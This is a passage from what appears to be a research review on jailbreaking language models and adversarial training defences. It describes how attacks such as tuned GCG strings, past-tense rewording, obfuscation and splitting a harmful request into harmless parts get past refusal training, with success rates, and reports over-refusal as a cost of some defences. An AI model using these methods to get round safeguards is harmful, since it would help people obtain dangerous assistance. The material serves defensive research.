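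Classifiers also benefit from context. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021), classifiers that saw the preceding turn as well as a chatbot's reply recognised safe replies better than those that saw only the reply, with a combined score for precision and recall of 86.8% compared with 81.2%. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues argue in *Safe for Whom?* that the harm from personal advice on health or money also depends on who is asking. A training set of isolated requests contains none of this information, so its labels reflect somebody's assumptions about the missing context.

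### How much people disagree about harm

People disagree even when they can see the whole conversation. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, each conversation had 104 ratings. Just over 60% of all ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

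Safety experts also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. A model that reproduced the experts' labels perfectly would score only 66% against the crowd. The "unsafe" category was broad enough to include political bias and product endorsements, so the figures probably overstate disagreement about requests for help with a crime. Aroyo and colleagues also could not fully separate sincere differences of opinion from mistakes.

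People disagree most about how harmful a prompt is in the range where a decision boundary is likely to fall. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, with most in between, and ratings varied most at middle and moderately high levels of harm. People who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings, and more educated raters gave lower ones. But raters' traits and the interactions between them explained only about 7% of the variance, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

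A simple calculation shows what this does to the training signal. Suppose that 60% of people would call a request harmful and that the label is the majority vote of three random raters. The label is "harmful" with probability

$$0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4=0.648$$

Two almost identical requests of this kind then get opposite labels with probability $2\times0.648\times0.352\approx0.46$. A model that fits both labels must put its decision boundary between the requests, so noisy labels can create local instability even if training works perfectly. Adversarial training makes the conflict worse because it spreads each label over the surrounding region, and the two regions overlap. Aroyo and colleagues report that most projects use only three to five raters per item. With about a hundred raters, the majority would say "harmful" about 98% of the time and the labels would seldom conflict, but the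 40% who disagree would have no influence on them. A developer can also make the labels more consistent with a written policy, but that does not make users agree with them.

### How much automated judges disagree

An attack success rate also depends on which answers are labeled harmful. Researchers usually leave that decision to an automated judge, often another language model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels. On 400 answers that included refusals, the best judge, JADES, agreed with people 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. The human labels were fairly reliable, with an agreement score of 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

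A second set of 330 answers contained no refusals and was harder for some judges. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with people on 85.5% of them, but only 64.7% of the answers it counted as successful attacks were actually successful. These figures imply about 30 false successes and 18 missed ones, so the attack success rate it measured, 26%, was close to the true 22% partly because the errors offset each other. JADES again did best, although the team that designed it had also built the first set of answers.

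*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for automated judges than Mu does. People labelled 6,642 answers that one judge had counted as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437 of them (22%). On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. Part of the contrast with Mu's results comes from the choice of answers, which left out the easy refusals. Because the first judge had counted every answer as harmful, the study also gives little evidence about how often judges miss harmful answers. Agreement between judges did not guarantee accuracy, since for some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous and wrong.

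The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open models and scored the answers in three ways:

| Method of scoring | Translation into rare languages | Persuasion | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard refusal phrase in the answer | 96.0% | 62.0% | 68.3% |
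| Trained classifier | 62.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Language model with a detailed marking scheme | 2.7% | 52.7% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first under the first two methods and last under the third. The researchers read one model's final answers and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Such answers contain no refusal and no harmful help.

Judges' errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Mu's figures imply that JADES recognises about 91% of successful attacks. If the true success rate is $s$, the measured rate is then roughly

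$$0.91\,s+0.058\,(1-s)$$

A defence that reduces the true attack success rate from 50% to 5% appears to reduce it from 48% to 10%, and a perfect defence still appears to fail 6% of the time. Repeated attempts increase the error, because researchers usually count a request as broken if any answer to it is graded as harmful. With ten harmless answers and independent grading errors, the chance of at least one false success is $1-0.942^{10}$, or about 45%. With a hundred answers, it is over 99%.

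Better judges would not remove all the uncertainty. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that even people find it hard to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work if they lack expertise. Researchers who study misclassified images have no comparable difficulty.

### Harmful wholes made of harmless parts

So far, the difficulty has been to find the right label for one request. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that sometimes no such label can settle the matter. Suppose that a harmful text $w$ consists of harmless parts $e_1,\dots,e_n$ put together according to a structure $S$:

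$$w=S(e_1,\dots,e_n)$$

A user who knows how a harmful output breaks down into parts can ask for each part in a separate conversation and assemble them afterwards. A filter that checks one conversation at a time finds nothing to block. Glukhov and colleagues use malicious software as an example, because its components are often used in legitimate programs.

Either label for a part is then wrong for somebody, because refusing it denies many honest programmers a routine function and providing it gives the malicious user one more component. The harm depends on the whole set of answers and on what the user does with them, but the ideal rule $T(x)$ takes only a single request as input.

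Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is limited because the user must know the structure and which parts to ask for. If the parts are single letters, the user has to know the entire harmful text beforehand and learns nothing from the model. The danger is greatest when the parts are hard to produce and the structure is easy to find, which they say needs to be assessed separately for each kind of harm. They recommend treating this as a security problem by limiting access and monitoring users. Monitoring could connect requests from one account but would be less effective against someone who spread them over several accounts or companies.

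### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards answers for being both safe and helpful, avoids some of these problems. Yuan and colleagues report that under its new policy on wrongdoing, the company judges an answer by whether it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A question about how car thieves work can get a broad overview without operational detail. The model then has less need to guess the asker's purpose, and two wordings of the same question can get the same answer.

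To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The versions differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the version trained on safe completions gave safer answers to dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On clearly malicious requests, it was about as safe as the version trained to refuse. Its safe answers to these requests were also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other version only refused.

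Those grades came from a language model given OpenAI's policy for judging safety. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence can look better than it is when it relies on a judge similar to the one used to test it. Training also used a policy-based grader, so the human evaluation is important. For each of 2,000 prompts, three to five people who did not see the policy compared the two versions' answers. The gain was mostly in helpfulness. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of its answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal version.

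When models trained on safe completions gave unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 Thinking was also a newer and more capable model, so its training method may not explain the whole difference.

The purpose of a request still matters under this method. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the policy requires the model to withhold even information it would otherwise give. Yuan and colleagues admit that their labels for intent were fairly subjective, and that their classifier called some requests malicious that were arguably dual-use. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion version also did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think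 the extra failures were probably less serious. Judging the answer also doesn't resolve the argument of Glukhov and colleagues, because each part of a divided harmful request can have a safe answer.

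## Does adversarial training protect against kinds of input left out of it?

Adversarial training usually gives a language model some protection against attack families that the training left out, but this protection ranges from almost complete to none. In the example in the plane, small alterations repaired the boundary near the training examples and did almost nothing for the left half. A real model may do better because it may process two very different attacks similarly, so that learning to resist one helps it resist the other. Much depends on whether the training alters the words of a request, their embeddings, or activations deeper inside the model.

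### Searching over words

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a language model against an attack that kept running during the training. The attack, GCG, adds a string of characters to a harmful request and tunes the string to make a particular harmful answer more likely. Tuning one string against a model with 7 billion parameters took about 20 minutes, far too long to repeat for every training example. Their method, R2D2, therefore keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and goes on improving them as the model changes. It runs for 500 rounds:

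1. Draw eight prompts from the pool, each paired with the harmful answer that the attack aims for.
2. Run five steps of the attack on each prompt, against the model in its current state.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss below.
4. After every 50 rounds, reset a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

For an attack prompt $x$, a harmful answer $t$ and a fixed refusal $r$, the loss is

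$$-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\log p_\theta(r\mid x)\;+\;L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The first term penalises the harmful answer, and the second rewards the refusal. The third is the usual loss on ordinary conversations, which keeps the model useful. The pool kept the computing time manageable. Five hundred rounds of eight prompts use 4,000 strings, and tuning each from scratch would have taken over 1,300 hours on one graphics processor. With the pool, the whole training took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours.

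GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model of the same size. Every other attack tested also succeeded less often than against the same model without R2D2. But R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that general protection may require training against several different attacks.

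### Perturbing embeddings

Words cannot change by small amounts, so an attack on words has to try out many replacements. Embeddings are lists of numbers, and the step-by-step method that Mądry and colleagues used on pixels works on them directly. This is called continuous adversarial training. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, set out its objective as follows. Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of a harmful request $x$, let $y$ be a harmful answer and let $\tilde y$ be a safe one. The simulated attacker looks for the shift

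$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta_j\|\le\varepsilon}\ \log p_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

where $\delta_j$ is the change to the embedding of the $j$-th word or word fragment. The training then lowers

$$-\alpha\,\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}\;-\;\log p_\theta(\text{good answer}\mid\text{ordinary prompt})$$

with $\alpha$ setting the weight of safety against usefulness. A shifted embedding generally matches no word at all, so the training uses inputs that no user could type.

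Even so, it protects against attacks made of real words. Fu and Wang trained six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and tried six attacks on each, using 100 harmful requests. Training took 6 to 16 minutes per model, partly because they adjusted only a small share of the parameters. For four of the attacks, the average success rates over the six models were:

| Attack | Before training | After training |
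|---|---|---|
| Tuned string (GCG) | 54% | 14% |
| Tuned string, different search method (BEAST) | 49% | 12% |
| Prompt template written by people (DeepInception) | 39% | 3% |
| Rewriting by a second language model (PAIR) | 42% | 10% |

The models also became much worse at ordinary tasks. On average, a judge preferred their answers to those of an older reference model 83% of the time before the training and 47% afterwards. For Mistral-7B, the figure fell from 91% to 16%. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from the models being less able to answer anything.

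### Why embedding changes can protect against altered words

Fu and Wang also offer a theory of this transfer for a much simpler model than a chatbot. Each prompt contains $N$ solved examples and a question. Each example is a list of numbers $x_i$ with an answer $y_i=w\cdot x_i$. The hidden list $w$ differs from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples. The model is a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and it first multiplies each $x_i$ by an embedding matrix $W$. During training, the attacker can shift every embedded example by up to $\varepsilon$. In the test, the attacker instead changes the last $M$ examples before embedding, each by up to $\rho$. This change represents adding a string to a request.

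A short calculation shows why the first kind of change can cover the second. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to an example, its embedding becomes

$$W(x+\delta)=Wx+W\delta,\qquad \|W\delta\|\le\sigma_{\max}\,\rho$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that $W$ can stretch any input. When $\varepsilon$ is at least $\sigma_{\max}\rho$, the training has already allowed for every such change.

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ also help, because the training makes the model more cautious about what it infers. Fu and Wang solve the problem exactly for an upper bound on the training loss. If each input is a single number with variance $v$, the embedding multiplies it by $a$, and the prompt contains many examples, their solution gives the correct prediction multiplied by

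$$\frac{a^{2}v}{a^{2}v+\varepsilon^{2}}$$

With $a^2v=1$ and $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, the factor is 0.8. An altered example then has a fifth less influence on the prediction, but the prediction is also a fifth too small when nobody attacks. For the general case, they prove that the average loss under the worst attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^{2}/N^{2})\sum_i\sigma_i^{4}}{\sigma_{\min}^{4}+\varepsilon^{4}}\right)+O(1)$$

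where the $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which the trained matrix stretches inputs in different directions. For a given matrix, the bound falls as $\varepsilon$ grows.

A falling upper bound does not prove that the loss falls, and its final constant remains however large $\varepsilon$ becomes. Training can also change the matrix. In the one-number case, doubling both $a$ and $\varepsilon$ leaves the factor unchanged, so the size of the allowed shift matters only relative to the scale of the embeddings. The theorem covers changes to some items in a prompt, not translating or reframing a whole request. It does not explain the measured protection against PAIR and DeepInception.

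Fu and Wang used the theory to design a variant that penalises uneven stretching by the embedding matrix. Vicuna-7B scored 65% for usefulness in the comparison with the reference model, up from 37% under the standard method, while most attacks succeeded only slightly more often. But Llama 3.1 8B's usefulness score fell to 30%, from 46% under the standard method.

### Perturbing inner activations

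Latent adversarial training moves the alteration further into the network. Write the network as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is its early layers and $g$ the rest. Ordinary adversarial training uses $g(f(x+\delta))$, and latent adversarial training uses

$$g\big(f(x)+\delta\big)$$

with the worst $\delta$ up to some size. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, argue that inner activations represent concepts more abstractly than raw inputs do. A failure that is hard to find by searching through inputs may then be easier to provoke from the inside, without any example of the input that would cause it.

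They tested this with photographs, using a collection of image distortions that Kaufmann and colleagues assembled in 2019 to measure robustness to unforeseen attacks. They used 18 of its attacks, leaving out the two that make small pixel changes of the usual kind. Latent training brought a 68% greater improvement than training on altered pixels on a combined measure of accuracy on ordinary and distorted pictures.

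Most versions of the network that Casper and colleagues saved while training it on altered pixels were less resistant to the 18 distortions than the network had been before this training. Some improved, which fits Kaufmann and colleagues' finding that such training can help. Protecting a network against one kind of alteration can therefore make it more vulnerable to another, much as training against synonyms made BERT worse with antonyms.

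The advantage was far smaller with text. When a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries was tested on attacks written by people, latent training improved the combined measure only 1.1% more than embedding training did. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and they found latent training sensitive to the choice of layer.

Developers can also combine these methods. Fu and Wang describe work by Dékány and colleagues (2025) in which training on both jailbreak prompts and shifted embeddings improved the results further.

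### A change of tense

R2D2 failed badly against a much simpler alteration. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They made up to 20 attempts per request and counted it as broken if any answer was harmful. They repeated the experiment with the future tense. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rates were:

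| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

Under a stricter judge, past-tense success rates were lower, at 56% for R2D2 and 65% for GPT-4o, but the past tense still raised the rate for every model. An older attack, using strings tuned against another model, worked on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% with GPT-4o, so OpenAI had apparently fixed that weakness but not the past-tense one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations for the difference between tenses: the safety data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or models may treat questions about history as harmless.

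All these models are now obsolete, but the second half of the experiment is still informative. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50. They mixed in varying numbers of ordinary conversations:

| Refusals as a share of the added data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
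| No added data | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training on a few hundred examples closed the gap, even for harmful subjects that the examples did not mention. The model generalised well between requests within an attack family, although its earlier training had not carried over to that family. Over-refusal was low only when ordinary conversations made up 98% of the data, and with that mix a quarter of the attacks still worked. The harmless requests in the test matched the harmful ones by topic and did not test genuine questions about history, which this training seems most likely to make the model refuse wrongly.

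### When only the position changes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, examined transfer at many model sizes. They worked mainly with classifiers, on tasks such as recognising spam, because it is clear when a classifier is wrong. They adversarially trained models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round they attacked 200 more examples with GCG, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds.

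During training, the tuned string always came at the end of the text. In models of every size, much of the protection carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that also puts its string at the end. When Howe and colleagues inserted the GCG string nine-tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they put the string at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, even though the task and the search method were the same as in training. They ran this last test only once per model because it took a lot of compute.

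Training on a weak attack did not prepare large models for a strong one either. Training on random strings lowered the success rate of GCG, the stronger attack, from above 95% to below 75% against small models, and larger models improved less.

Larger models used examples more efficiently in adversarial training, but they didn't use computing power more efficiently. At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, doubling the computing power used for the attack helped the attacker more than doubling the computing power used for training helped the defender. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually reverse.

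### Protection from plain requests alone

Some recent defences transfer much better. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves a model's parameters unchanged and adjusts a fifth of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. A small added function learns to strengthen or weaken each head according to the prompt. The training data consisted of 15 harmful requests paired with refusals in the model's own style, and 15 harmless requests paired with its normal answers.

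Obidov and colleagues tried this on five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and tested each on 2,115 harmful prompts of nine kinds. They varied what the 15 harmful examples contained:

| Harmful training examples | Harmful prompts rejected | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (undefended models) | 71.2% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 10.32% |
| Jailbreaks written by people only | 98.32% | 11.12% |
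| GCG strings only | 97.18% | 11.44% |
| All three kinds | 96.58% | 10.08% |

Training on fifteen plain requests worked almost as well as training on a mixture of three kinds, with little extra over-refusal. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model needs examples of each attack family. The models could probably already refuse, and the attacks only kept the refusal from starting. Similarly, when Ivanova added the English refusal direction, her model refused many more requests in Tajik.

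Two features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. Developers had already trained all five models, possibly on some of these attacks, so "unseen" means only that an attack was absent from the 15 new examples. The nine kinds of attack also have limited variety. Six are automated searches for a string, and none specifically tests translation, ciphers or changes of tense.

A model can also get a high rejection rate by refusing everything. Ordinary fine-tuning on 30 examples of all three kinds produced models that rejected 96.1% of the harmful prompts but gave helpful answers to only 25% of ordinary requests. With AttentionSwitch trained on plain requests, models gave helpful answers to 98.5% of ordinary requests.

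A second defence also transfers broadly. *Snare* (2026) describes training aimed at tuned strings. This training reduced the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from 38% to 4%, of attacks that rely on linguistic restructuring from 41% to 8%, and of PAIR from 17% to 6%.

### Fixed attacks and adapted attacks

The main AttentionSwitch test used fixed prompts, apparently made against the undefended models. Obidov and colleagues also ran two of the attacks again with the defence in place, so that the attacks could respond to it. For the version trained on plain requests, the average success rates over the five models were:

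| Attack | No defence | Defence, fixed prompts | Defence, adapted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

The defence still prevented more than half of the successes, and did better on average than the two other defences in the same test. But adaptation nearly tripled the attack success rate. In the worst case, PAIR against Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 1.7% to 21.7%.

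The definition of robust risk explains why fixed tests flatter a defence. If $\delta_0$ is an alteration that somebody chose to fool another model, then

$$L(\theta,x+\delta_0,y)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

A fixed test measures the left side, and a determined attacker can reach the right side. A defence can lower the left side just by moving the model's weak points away from the old prompts.

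Attackers can also keep trying. With GPT-4o, a single past-tense rewording worked on 57% of requests, and at least one of 20 attempts worked on 88%. If every attempt on every request had an independent 57% chance, 20 attempts would have worked on practically all of them, so some requests must have been consistently harder. A test with one attempt per request would have missed about a third of the requests that worked within 20 attempts.

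An adapted test can still be too easy. Rando and colleagues point out that automated searches work less well on text than on pixels, and that people still find more effective attacks than programs do. They add that nobody has a satisfactory way to limit what counts as an attack on a language model, since any prompt might produce a harmful answer. Defenders therefore cannot search the whole perturbation set as they can with small pixel changes, and the original tests of several defences overestimated their strength. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who knew the defence could get past most existing safeguards.

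### Released models

The protection in released models is uneven. In November 2026, Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses Across Seven Large Language Models*, compared five ways of putting harmful requests to seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 50 prompts of each type and counted answers that were at least partly harmful:

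| Type of prompt | All seven models | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 7.7% | 0% |
| Claim to override the model's rules | 8.0% | 0% |
| Role-play | 14.0% | 6% |
| Hypothetical framing | 53.4% | 32% |
| Obfuscated or foreign-language text | 62.3% | 62% |

The ranking fits mismatched generalisation, since the models mostly refused direct requests but often failed when the same sort of request was obfuscated. The percentages are doubtful, though. The judge rated only 7.1% of the answers to obfuscated requests as fully harmful, and a preliminary human check found much less harm overall than the judge did. The judge, Phi-4, was also one of the models tested. The comparison shows where protection was missing, but it does not show why, because Niloy and Rahaman did not control what any model had seen in training.

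The same difficulty affects the large commercial models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks, although about one request in twelve still got past its refusals. Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Anthropic's other recent models on single harmful requests. Neither result shows whether protection transferred from training on other attacks or came from training on the attacks in the test. As Rando and colleagues note, companies update closed models without announcing it and add other safeguards, so outsiders often cannot tell which part stopped an attack.

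Those other safeguards can also have coverage gaps. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, separate filters blocked 78% of harmful requests in the present tense but only 27% of the past-tense versions. The past-tense attack still succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview, though many of the answers were less specific and less useful to an attacker.

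## How far does broader training data close the gap?

Broader training data closes much of the gap for attacks that resemble the new examples, but less of it for other attacks. It can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, especially if the new data contains no harmless requests that look dangerous. To produce more varied data automatically, researchers have worked backwards from harmful answers, trained one model to attack another, selected varied examples from a large collection, and generated examples from a list of rules.

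### Working backwards from harmful answers

Hu and colleagues designed Distributional Adversarial Training to reduce the data error, the part of the robust risk that comes from poor coverage. They needed many different prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer. An ordinary language model generates an answer from a prompt, but a diffusion language model can also generate a prompt from an answer because it can fill in missing words anywhere in a text. Given a harmful answer with a blank space before it, the model fills the blank with a prompt that fits the answer.

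1. Take 100 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench training set, each with a harmful answer.
2. Generate 1,000 prompts for each answer with LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model.
3. Try every prompt on the model that needs protection, have an automated judge score the responses for harm, and keep the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour.
4. Train the model on these 1,600 prompts, with a simulated attacker shifting their embeddings as in continuous adversarial training.

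Let $\ell(x,y,\delta)$ be the loss from continuous adversarial training: the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the harmful answer $y$ and that of a refusal, when the embeddings of prompt $x$ are shifted by $\delta$. Distributional training lowers

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\ell(x,y,\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ordinary}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

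where $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the distribution of prompts from the diffusion model. The second part is the retention term. It measures how far the model's responses to ordinary prompts have moved from those it gave before the training, when its parameters were $\theta_0$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. Hu and colleagues put no effective limit on the size of the shift. They limited only the number of steps in the search, to 20 for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B.

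### Results on two models

The tests used 100 harmful requests from another collection, JailbreakBench. Besides GCG and PAIR, the attacks included 1,000 random changes to spelling and word order, 1,000 repeated attempts with the unaltered request, and a set of 1,024 prompts from the diffusion model. An attack counted as successful if any of its attempts worked. The last column shows how many harmless requests each model answered on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

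| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random changes | Unaltered request | Diffusion prompts | At least one attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous adversarial | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
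| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, no embedding shifts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Distributional | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Circuit breakers redirect the internal activity behind harmful answers, and MixAT combines jailbreak prompts with shifted embeddings. Distributional training reduced the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded to 36%, compared with 77% to 94% for the earlier defences. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share was 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for continuous training.

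The method needed both generated prompts and embedding shifts. Without the shifts, the model resisted most diffusion prompts but failed against random changes on 88% of requests. Without the generated prompts, it resisted random changes better but was more vulnerable to diffusion prompts. This fits the split into data error and search error.

On Llama 3, distributional training lowered XSTest compliance from 66% to 46%. This drop was no larger than with continuous training alone, so the generated prompts did not add to over-refusal. They may have on Qwen2.5-14B, where compliance fell from 75% to 54% with continuous training and to 46% with distributional training. Circuit breakers look better on this measure partly because their training data included XSTest. Hu and colleagues could reduce over-refusal by changing the weight of the retention term and the number of search steps. At settings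 where the model answered nearly as many harmless requests as before, it was still about as robust against diffusion prompts as models trained with the earlier methods.

### Does the test favour the method?

Almost all of the advantage on Llama 3 came from the diffusion prompts, which the researchers generated by the same method as the training data. On the other four attacks, the average success rate was 4.5% with distributional training, 4.3% with continuous training and 2.5% with MixAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were 2.0%, 8.5% and 1.8%, respectively. The test requests came from a different collection, so the model had not simply memorised the prompts, but it could have learned to recognise the diffusion model's writing style.

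Another experiment somewhat supports this suspicion. After continuous training without generated prompts, diffusion prompts succeeded on 88% of requests. The rate was 54% with one generated prompt per behaviour and 22% with 16. The first generated prompt therefore seems to have helped about as much as the next fifteen. The comparison is rough because the experiments evidently used different settings. In the main table, the rate for 16 prompts is 32% rather than 22%.

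Familiarity with the style cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the content of the examples also mattered. Hu and colleagues also trained a model on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts for each behaviour. The attack still succeeded on 61% of requests, compared with 22% after training on the 16 most effective prompts, although both sets came from the same generator. The main tests do not include changes of tense or translations, which would have been more informative.

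### What the error bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that the robust risk on generated prompts is close to the population robust risk if the generated prompts are close to real ones. They measure closeness by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Let $q(x\mid y)$ be the distribution of real prompts that lead to the harmful answer $y$, and let $\ell_{\text{rob}}$ be the loss under the worst allowed alteration. If this loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

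$$\Big|\sum_x \big(q(x\mid y)-p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)\big)\,\ell_{\text{rob}}\Big|\ \le\ M\sum_x\big|q(x\mid y)-p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)\big|\ =\ 2M\cdot\text{TV}$$

Averaging over harmful answers, with $\varepsilon$ as the largest value the average distance can have, gives

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\ \le\ 2M\varepsilon$$

If $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the two risks can differ by up to 0.6. If the loss is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a safe one, that is a difference of 30 percentage points in the failure rate. A model that never failed on generated prompts could still fail on 30% of real ones. This would happen if 30% of real prompts were in codes that the generator never produced and the model gave harmful answers to all of them.

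Nobody knows whether 0.3 is realistic. Hu and colleagues did not measure $\varepsilon$, and measuring it would require knowing the distribution of real prompts. The theorem also applies to prompts sampled directly from the diffusion model, but the training used only the most effective 1.6% of them. Even a small $\varepsilon$ would limit only the average over natural prompts, and an attacker can choose a very unusual prompt.

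### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

A generator can start from harmful requests instead of harmful answers. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to rewrite harmful requests and another model to refuse the rewrites. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to scores for its outputs. The attacker's instructions contained no examples of jailbreaks, so it had to find effective framings by trial and error, though its pretraining data probably included material about jailbreaks.

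The attacker's reward for a rewrite was

$$R=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}\times I$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise. The scores $s$ and $c$, both from 0 to 1, measure how specific and convincing the answer is, and $I$ measures how well it fulfils the original request. Multiplying by $I$ prevents the attacker from earning a good reward by simply rewriting a harmful request into a harmless one. Such a rewrite may get a specific, convincing answer, but $I$ is then close to zero and so is the reward. If the scores were added, the attacker would still earn a good reward.

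The defender, Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on about 800 plain requests and 800 rewrites that had got past it. Reinforcement learning raised its refusal rate on the rewrites from zero to 48%. With this method, the model learns by comparing several of its answers to the same prompt, so it learns little when it refuses every time or complies every time. Markasserithodi and colleagues therefore collected the model's best refusals, added artificial ones where it had produced none, and trained it to imitate them along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

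They then tested the defender on five attack families that its training had left out. For comparison, they ran the same training with prompts from PAIR in place of the attacker's rewrites. The score below runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully specific and convincing harmful answer, and each figure is an average over two sets of requests:

| Attack | Before training | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on CHASE rewrites |
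|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Branching search over rewrites (TAP) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Mutation of existing prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
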